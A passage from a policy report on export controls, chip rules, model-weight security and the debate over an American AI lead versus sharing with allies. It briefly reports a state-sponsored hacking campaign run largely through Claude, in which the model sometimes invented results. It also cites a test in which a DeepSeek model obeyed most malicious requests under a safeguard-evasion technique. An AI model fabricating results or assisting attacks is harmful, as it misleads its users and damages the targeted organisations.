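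Wassenaar kept CoCom's consensus rule, but a member can no longer use it to stop another's sale. Any member can, however, keep a new item off the control list, which leaves the others without a common control on it.

Russia has used this veto power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes Russia's vetoes as arguably the most significant challenge facing the supplier groups. The members still meet and agree on minor changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

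Larger proposals now tend to start in Wassenaar but take effect elsewhere. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states have adopted the controls blocked in Wassenaar into their own law. These controls cover quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven European Union countries with such national lists, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that the lists can differ in wording and coverage.

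The EU then tried to restore some uniformity. Its 2025 list included items that EU members supported but the supplier groups had not unanimously approved, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. An update in September 2026 again went beyond what all Wassenaar members had agreed. It added some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

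Observers disagree about how useful the Wassenaar Arrangement still is. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* argues that the supplier groups have become less relevant in practice, and points to proposals for a "Wassenaar minus one" that would continue without Russia. It adds that Russia has reportedly used the information members share for intelligence collection. SIPRI's view is that the proposed alternatives have gained little traction and that Wassenaar still gives members a place to work out controls together. The national lists partly support SIPRI's view, because governments are adopting controls that they discussed there. But other members do not have to adopt the same controls, so a buyer can look for a country that has not.

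American engagement has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. SIPRI is also concerned about the motives behind export controls. The groups' controls traditionally apply to all recipients for the sake of common security, but the United States has used export controls to bargain in trade talks with China, and China has retaliated with controls on critical minerals. Governments that see controls used this way have less reason to trust one another's proposals for new ones.

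Three other groups deal with weapons of mass destruction:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975 after India's first nuclear test, covers nuclear material, equipment and know-how. Its members normally supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Both Russia and China belong.
- The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, covers ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Russia is not a member and so has no veto.
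- The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver such weapons. It is strictest on those that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Russia is a member.

All three work by consensus and leave licensing to national governments. None can bind a supplier outside the group.

### Supply on conditions

A supplier can also offer conditional access, which lets a vetted user benefit from a technology under limits the supplier can enforce or withdraw. In nuclear trade, the usual condition is inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The customer declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras. US cooperation agreements normally also give the United States the right to demand its material and equipment back if the customer tests a nuclear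 explosive. Inspectors can report missing material, but they cannot physically stop a government from taking it, and they may not know about a secret plant.

Arms sellers use end-use monitoring to check that a product is still with the approved user and serving the approved purpose. The State Department checks weapons that American companies sell directly, and the Defense Department checks those that the U.S. government sells to other governments. For the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, officials visit the storage site and compare serial numbers with their records. Officials cannot inspect every site, and they need the customer's permission to enter.

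A weaker export version needs less monitoring because the limit is part of the product. The United States sells Abrams tanks abroad without the depleted-uranium armour that its own army uses. When it first restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, one threshold was the speed at which chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. When the government changed the thresholds in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip to stay below them. A customer can make up for some weaknesses by buying more chips, and a weaker version is no easier for the supplier to take back than a full one.

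### Renting computing power

A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in another country and train an AI model on them over the internet, without any chip crossing China's border. The American government closed part of this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

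Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between them.

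A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence if the centre starts renting to such a customer after the sale, even if they took no part in it. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

The government also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, in which chips sold to an approved buyer end up with someone else. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Chip sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, but shell companies may make the owners hard to identify. Customers can also stay below the threshold by dividing their work among unrelated providers.

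### Weights, hosted models and staged release

American export rules no longer have an entry for model weights. The outgoing Biden administration added one in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration never enforced the scheme, and a November 2026 rule removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster notes. The government still has other powers over models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The conditions on H200 sales also limit where weights trained on those chips may go.

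Protecting an AI model's weights falls largely to the company that owns them. It can encrypt the files, let few employees copy them, require two people to approve a transfer, and cap the rate at which data leaves the building. Because the files are large, the cap gives guards time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer at 10 megabits a second. None of these measures helps once a thief has a copy.

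Hosted access, already the normal way to sell a frontier model, lets a company share what a model can do without sharing the weights. The company can ask users for identification and give vetted users, such as security researchers, more freedom. It checks compliance through its own logs and automated filters. Users can evade these controls by using false identities or resellers, and the company cannot take back answers already given. A rival can also collect large numbers of answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation.

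In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems before going further. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the weights of a small version in February, larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November. A company that hosts its model can do the same by admitting a few organisations first. It can also withdraw access if something goes wrong, which OpenAI could not do once it had published the weights. The developer sets the pace unless a government steps in, and a competitor's release can make the delay pointless.

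### Chips that prove or limit their own use

Some researchers want to build the controls into the chips. The simplest idea is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Norway is not in China, but it would not show who is using it.

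Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a more ambitious proposal. Each AI chip would have a secure processor beside it, inside a casing that detects tampering. The secure processor would check the chip's work against a set of rules, such as a ban on very large training runs without a permit, and block work that broke them. It could also sign a statement that the chip had followed the rules, which an outsider could verify without seeing the owner's data or code. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could update the rules without replacing the chips.

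FlexHEG is a proposal, and the January 2026 licensing conditions require nothing like it. The casing would have to withstand tampering by a government that had the chip in its own laboratory and years to work on it. States would also have to agree on who may change the rules, because anyone who controlled the updates could shut down other people's computers. Chips already sold would remain outside the system.

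Small experiments would probably escape too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new algorithms in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s have about 1% of the computing power at which the November rule on renting applies. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The paper lists 28 other ways to support limits on AI research, from rewards for whistleblowers to chips that run only approved models, but acknowledges that some are not ready to use. Several, such as reviewing research before publication, resemble the older instruments.

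### Which gaps the instruments affect

The table shows each instrument's usual effect on the leading state's three gaps.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Gap with rivals | Gap with allies | Gap between armed forces and civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and the born-secret rule | In force | Keeps open | Keeps open unless the government agrees to share | Keeps open |
| Export licences, including the foreign direct product rule | In force | Keep open | Often narrow, since allies get licences more easily | Little effect at home |
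| Deemed export rule | In force | Keeps open | Can keep open, depending on the technology | Little effect on citizens |
| Supplier groups | In force, but Russia blocks many additions in three of the four | Keep open if the rival is outside the group | Narrow among members | Little effect |
| Inspections and end-use monitoring | In force | Limit military use of what the rival receives | Let the supplier share more | Can keep civilian supplies out of military use |
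| Weaker export versions | In use | Narrow partly | Narrow partly | None, unless civilians at home also get the weaker version |
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | In force | Keep open | Can affect allies that host data centres | Little effect at home |
| Security for model weights | In use, mostly by companies | Keeps open | Keeps open | Keeps open unless the company offers hosted access |
| Hosted access | In use | Keeps open if the company can identify users | Narrows | Narrows, within the company's limits |
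| Staged release | In use | Keeps open for a time | Depends on who gets access first | Keeps open for a time if the armed forces get access first |
| FlexHEG | Proposal | Could permit sales with limits on use | Could let allies verify each other's use | Depends on the rules in the chip |

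## The case for keeping the lead

For years the United States tried to stay a fixed distance ahead of its rivals in computing, letting exporters sell older chips as newer ones appeared. Jake Sullivan (2022), an adviser to President Joe Biden, announced the end of this "sliding scale" approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology conference. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that for foundational technologies such as advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

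Officials of both parties now hold some version of this view, as do think-tank researchers and the head of a leading AI company. Kroenig's theory would predict roughly this view from the strongest state, which has the most to lose when a capability spreads.

### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that AI will decide which countries are militarily strong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this claim most boldly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, drone production and intelligence. He thinks a country just three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

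The obvious objection is that nuclear forces able to survive an attack would still deter one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei replies that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. If nuclear deterrence does survive, a lead in AI is worth much less than his comparison suggests.

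Supporters of keeping the lead also argue that the rival would use the technology badly. A dictator needs police, soldiers and informers, some of whom refuse orders. Amodei argues that AI could replace them, and could read a whole population's messages to list everyone who disagrees with the government. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, calls this "personalized state power" in his Senate committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He asks whether AI will serve governments restrained by courts and elections or governments that nothing restrains. Amodei is less sure that democracies are safe. He ranks them second among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, and would ban them from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

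Advocates also say that a lead would improve safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will rush out models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give them time to set rules and a stronger position in talks with Beijing. It cites a test by the American government's AI standards centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

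The test is evidence that the Chinese model had weaker safeguards, but not that a bigger lead would make American companies more careful. Those companies also race one another, and a two-year lead over China would not change that. The bargaining argument is a little stronger, since a country with something to offer can ask for something in return. But a rival that is falling behind may choose a preventive attack over a bargain.

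The last part of the argument is that denying a rival the technology is easier than an arms race. Amodei argues that if a rival had equally powerful AI, the only defence against its drones and hackers would be comparable AI, drones and hackers. Refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines is simpler, and he calls that perhaps the most important single action available. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. If the estimate is right, a fairly small group of American and allied suppliers can hold back China's entire AI chip industry.

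Advocates seldom quantify the drawbacks of either option. Denial has drawbacks beyond lost sales, and Feith's own testimony contains an example. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, then shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate. The comparison also depends on how long the controls delay a rival. If the rival gets comparable AI anyway, the leading state faces an arms race on top of the drawbacks of denial.

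Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, because they would hold back Chinese companies that compete with it. That is a reason to check its factual claims about those companies against other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the lead is for

These advocates support many of the same controls but want different things from them. Sullivan wanted an edge in the technologies on which others depend, and saw export controls as a weapon in their own right. He cited Russia, which he said had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. He later told the podcast host Labenz that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict.

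Amodei's aim has grown since January 2025, when he wanted to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance and said that everyone, including people in China, should have AI's benefits in science and medicine. His essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, contrasted a world in which both countries have powerful AI with one in which only the United States and its allies do. He preferred the second, even if it proved temporary. A year later he wrote that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the coalition would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that meets its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

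Feith wants the lead to serve American industry as well as security. He defines success as American chips, cloud services, models and applications winning markets around the world, with China excluded as a customer for the best of them. The Trump administration talks mainly about winning. In October 2026 the president set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", as he put it (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its co-chair Scott Kupor said, "We need to win" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). Yet the administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a decision Feith criticises.

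Each purpose implies a different answer to how much lead is enough. Anthropic's argument about safety yields a specific figure, 12 to 24 months. A coalition that hopes to admit everyone could in principle eventually stop denying others the technology. Neither winning nor keeping a lead "as large as possible" has an obvious end point. Sullivan himself later wrote in Foreign Affairs that Washington needs a clear definition of success.

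### China's draft controls

China withholds technology too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 items to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The formal notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 items on AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

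The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. In AI, for example, it would ban exports of technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences to export technology that helps find weaknesses in software, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The bans would also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

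For models on the restricted list, the main question is whether the technology itself leaves China:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
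| Releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Exports AI technology to a data centre abroad that it built and runs | Automatic licence |
| Exports technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |

While the government finishes the list, exporters must register before they sell or license any of the technologies abroad, even if the deal is already under way. They must also register if a foreign company is about to take control of the technology's owner. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

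The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and is not targeting any country. That aim explains the ban on malicious code, but not the draft's ban on exporting methods for making the next generation of solar panels, which looks more like protecting an industrial lead. The draft is fairly permissive on AI, since open-source releases can continue, but that may change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

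Supporters of American primacy can fairly point out that Beijing treats AI as something worth withholding. The draft is weaker evidence that withholding American technology works. Each government withholds what it is best placed to withhold, which is chips and chipmaking machines for the United States and know-how for China.

### From a technical lead to a military one

The case for keeping the lead depends on the premise that better technology makes a stronger military. History only partly supports this, and three lines of research explain why.

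Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. If an innovation is expensive, only rich states adopt it. If it requires new training, new careers and new ideas about how to fight, established forces may fail to adopt it even when they can afford it, because these changes threaten the people in charge.

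Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain invented them, but the United States and Japan got more from them by changing how their navies worked. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918 and began the interwar period well ahead. However, the new Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft, also in 1918, and kept control for almost two decades, and many British admirals expected carriers mainly to scout for battleships. The United States and Japan learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and in 1926 Congress required the captains of American carriers to be aviators. By 1941 Japan could send six carriers against Pearl Harbor in a single attack, which Britain could not have matched.

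In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly, which should encourage a state that wants to stay ahead. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has around 300,000 today. Much of the knowledge of how to make them work together comes from the experience of engineers and suppliers, so a spy can't get it by stealing the blueprints.

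Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's counterpart, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of American aircraft data. Early J-20s relied on Russian engines, but China has since built hundreds of the aircraft and fitted its own engines. The F-22's complexity delayed China by many years but did not give the United States a permanent monopoly.

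Their argument applies better to making AI than to using it. Building a frontier model takes scarce skills and chips that few companies can make. But someone who steals the finished weights has a working model, while someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build the engine.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as advocates assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve many industries at once. He argues that great powers rise by spreading these technologies through the whole economy, and that this takes decades and a wide base of ordinary engineers.

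By the late 1980s, for example, Japanese companies sold about half the world's semiconductors, but Japan did not become the leading economic power that many Americans expected. Ding's explanation is that computers spread further through American industry, partly because American universities trained many more people in software. On this view, a state worried about China should put more effort into training and adoption at home and less into guarding the frontier. However, Ding's theory is about long-run economic power, so it is little help in judging a weapon that might matter in a war next year.

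A country's lead in developing models can shrink or disappear if its armed forces adopt them more slowly than its rival's. Suppose the leading country's companies finish a model 7 months before the rival's, but its armed forces take 18 months to put the model into use and the rival's take 12. The leader's forces are then only 1 month ahead (7 + 12 − 18). If they took 20 months, the rival would field its model first. With a lead of 18 months, in the middle of the range Anthropic wants, the leader's forces would be a year ahead under the original adoption times of 18 and 12 months.

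The best argument for a long lead may be that it protects against slow adoption. Amodei comes close to making this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he suggests that at equal levels of AI, China would probably direct more talent and money to military uses. Anthropic's *2028* also accepts that a country with slightly worse models could gain the advantage by adopting them faster. Both points are reasons not to treat a lead in models as a lead in power.

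### Military use of frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces have started to use frontier models. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that the American command for the Middle East was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during strikes on Iran. These reports don't show that either operation would have gone differently without Claude, and American forces were far stronger than their opponents in any case.

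The evidence about China is thinner. Anthropic says that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Reuters, which doesn't share Anthropic's stake in the matter, found tenders, patents and research papers in 2025 that describe similar projects, but could not establish that all the products existed. In one document, researchers in Xi'an said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. This is a developer's claim about speed, and nobody has shown publicly that the system's plans were good.

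Feith cites two operations from June 2025 as signs of a new kind of war: Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders and nuclear leaders, and Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which hit Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones. Public accounts do not show that a frontier model was important to either. Feith describes the Ukrainian drones as autonomous, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many human operators. Ukraine, whose economy is smaller than Russia's, succeeded through cheap drones, smuggling and careful planning.

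The best-documented effects of frontier models are in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. Frontier models have also helped defenders. Using Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that Anthropic gave to selected partners, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

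The attack on the 30 organisations complicates the argument for primacy. The attackers, who Anthropic says were working for the rival, used an American model. They got access as customers of the company, so withholding the weights and restricting chips did not keep the capability from them.

### Why AI might be different

Advocates of primacy can reply that aircraft carriers and jet engines are poor guides to AI, because even an experienced navy needs years to build another carrier, while an armed force could install a better model on thousands of computers in days. Anthropic says that a government could field new abilities, for instance in targeting or finding software weaknesses, in weeks. AI might also do much of the work of adoption, such as training staff or writing the code that connects it to old radios and databases, in which case Horowitz's obstacle would shrink with every new model.

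AI can also speed up its own improvement. More chips let a company run more experiments and find better methods, and the better models that result help design their successors. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage" in which the leader keeps extending its lead. In that case, a rival that excelled at adoption would be adopting models that fell further behind, and it would not have the decades that Ding's theory allows.

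The reply is plausible, but each part has limits. Easy copying helps spies steal a model as much as it helps armies deploy it. Drones and missiles still need factories, and China's industrial base is very large. Commanders still have to decide what a model may do and who answers for its mistakes, however fast their computers are. Installing a new model on a secret network may also require months of security checks.

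Measuring the time between a model's completion and its routine use by combat units would help to settle the matter. If that time fell to weeks and stayed there over several generations of models, the organisational barrier would look much lower than it was for carriers. Trials would also show whether the size of the lead matters, by comparing otherwise identical units that have the newest model, a model a year older, or no AI. If the first two units performed equally well and both beat the third, AI would be useful but a one-year lead would add no further advantage.

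The gap between the leading models would test the claim that AI self-improvement compounds the leader's advantage. If it does, the gap should widen by more than the difference in computing power would explain, even while rivals copy what they can. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, though it called such estimates uncertain. If the lead stayed at several months, that would count against a runaway advantage, at least so far. Outsiders can follow this measure most easily because armed forces rarely publish fielding dates or exercise results.

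## The case for sharing with allies and customers on conditions

Even with a large lead over China, the United States would still have to decide how much American AI countries such as Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates may use. Advocates of conditional access would let these countries use a great deal of it, but would limit what they do with it and keep the right to withdraw it. They think refusal does more harm than it appears to, because a friendly country that cannot buy a technology usually gets it some other way.

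### The argument

Sharing makes partners harder to attack, which matters most where they run the same software or depend on one another's networks. OpenAI argued in April 2026 against limiting its best hacking models to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. OpenAI sells these models, so it gains from wider access even if its argument is wrong.

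Sales also help pay for the next generation of the technology. Training a frontier model costs the same whether ten countries use it or a hundred, so a company with more customers can spend more on the next one.

A supplier can also set rules that its customers would not otherwise accept. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the customer's nuclear facilities, including those supplied by other countries, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) traces the idea to 1957, when an American government report argued that leadership in peaceful atomic energy would help win acceptance for safeguards. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

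This influence depends on having customers. In *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, Miller notes that American firms were building only a handful of the fifty-odd power reactors then under construction. Miller advises Washington to stop demanding the "gold standard", a formal promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, because buyers can get reactors from Russia without making that promise.

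Refusing to share technology helps a rival more when the rival can offer a substitute. Chinese companies make too few advanced AI chips to replace American ones in many countries, so a government that Washington refuses may have to wait. But anyone refused an American AI model can download a good Chinese one today.

The argument for conditional sharing is awkward because its advocates want partners to be both strong and dependent, and a partner may notice that they want it dependent.

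### Britain, 1940 to 1958

Britain at first led research on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed only a small amount of the rare form of uranium. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade American officials to start a full-scale programme. When President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, the British responded coolly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. A year later the Americans had overtaken the British and were restricting the information they shared.

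Winston Churchill restored the partnership at Quebec in August 1943. Besides exchanging research, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without the other's consent. British scientists moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, where they worked on the design of the bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it.

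These were secret promises between leaders, and most members of Congress knew nothing of them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That spring, members had learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which made them less inclined to share. The act ended the exchange, although British scientists had helped produce much of the information it withheld.

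A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. They feared that the United States might again withdraw from Europe, and they did not want to depend on an ally that had just broken off the partnership. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain built its own reactors to make plutonium and tested its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, less than six years after the decision. The design was much like that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

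The United States did gain something from the cut-off. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before America used the bomb, and let the United States take a larger share of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for information on a few subjects. In 1949 the two governments discussed a broader bargain, in which Britain would scale back its programme and receive American-made bombs. The talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and given the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

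Cooperation returned in stages. Congress allowed limited exchanges with allies in 1954. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to allow more. Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb two weeks after that promise. Congress then changed the law to permit sharing weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition only Britain met.

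The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Britain soon adopted an American warhead design in place of its own and bought an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine. From 1959 it could trade plutonium for American enriched uranium. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the governments removed the expiry date from the part that had needed periodic renewal.

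The American cut-off did not prevent a British bomb. It probably delayed one, and it made Britain pay to repeat work that Americans had already done. The 1949 talks suggest that an offer of American bombs might have kept the British programme small, though nobody can know, since Britain also wanted a bomb for status. The "substantial progress" rule later rewarded Britain for building the weapon that the 1946 act was meant to keep from it.

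Klaus Fuchs is the best evidence against sharing. Cooperation with Britain, a close ally, let in a spy who saved the Soviet Union considerable time. But the 1946 Atomic Energy Act came too late to stop that leak, and Americans at Los Alamos also spied for Moscow.

Britain was also an unusual ally because it had industry, uranium and a team that had already built a bomb. Most countries that the United States refused in those years had none of these and could not have responded as Britain did. The case is a warning about refusing capable allies, and today only a few countries come close to the United States in AI.

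### Chips for three groups of countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set conditions for access to chips worldwide through a single rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
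| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

Most of the conditions were in the exceptions. A second-tier government could double its country's limit by agreeing to match American export controls and security standards. A cloud company based in a first-tier country could build in second-tier countries without counting towards their limits if it passed security checks, kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-tier countries, and put no more than 7% in any single country outside the first tier. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the limits either.

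The tiers offended countries that thought of themselves as close allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, including Poland, which hosts American troops. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that second-tier countries would turn to China for a reliable supply of computing power. Microsoft had a commercial interest because it wanted to build data centres in those countries, and China had few chips to spare. Still, a government planning for the next decade might well have shared his concern.

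The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened American firms and insulted countries in the second tier. In the same week it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. After that, access depended more on bargains with individual governments.

An executive order of July 2025 went further and made exports a goal in themselves. It created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can back those with loans and guarantees. The companies still need any export licences the law requires. According to an analysis from CEPA, a think-tank on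 transatlantic relations, the administration aimed in this period to make American technology indispensable.

The packages have a practical advantage over tiers because they give the supplier more to withdraw. A customer that builds its public services on an American company's models, cloud and security tools has a continuing relationship with that company, while one that buys only chips can run any model on them, including a Chinese one.

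### Allies and the strongest models in 2026

In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which made the question of access urgent. At the G7 summit in France that month, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest frontier models. CEPA says allied cooperation may be the only realistic way to control software that crosses borders easily, and cites a report that China had gained access to Mythos anyway. It also warns that Washington could add countries to the trusted list or drop them at will, leaving allies to compete for places.

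Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the order was no longer in force by early July, but that the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again. Anthropic continued with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and meanwhile had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards.

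The NATO allies met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the dispute would probably be discussed informally and barely feature in the official programme. American agencies were already testing Mythos for defence and spying. Only a few other countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it at first, and EU institutions had openly demanded access. NATO had no common rule on who could use Mythos, the best tool for finding holes in its members' networks, even though the allies promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

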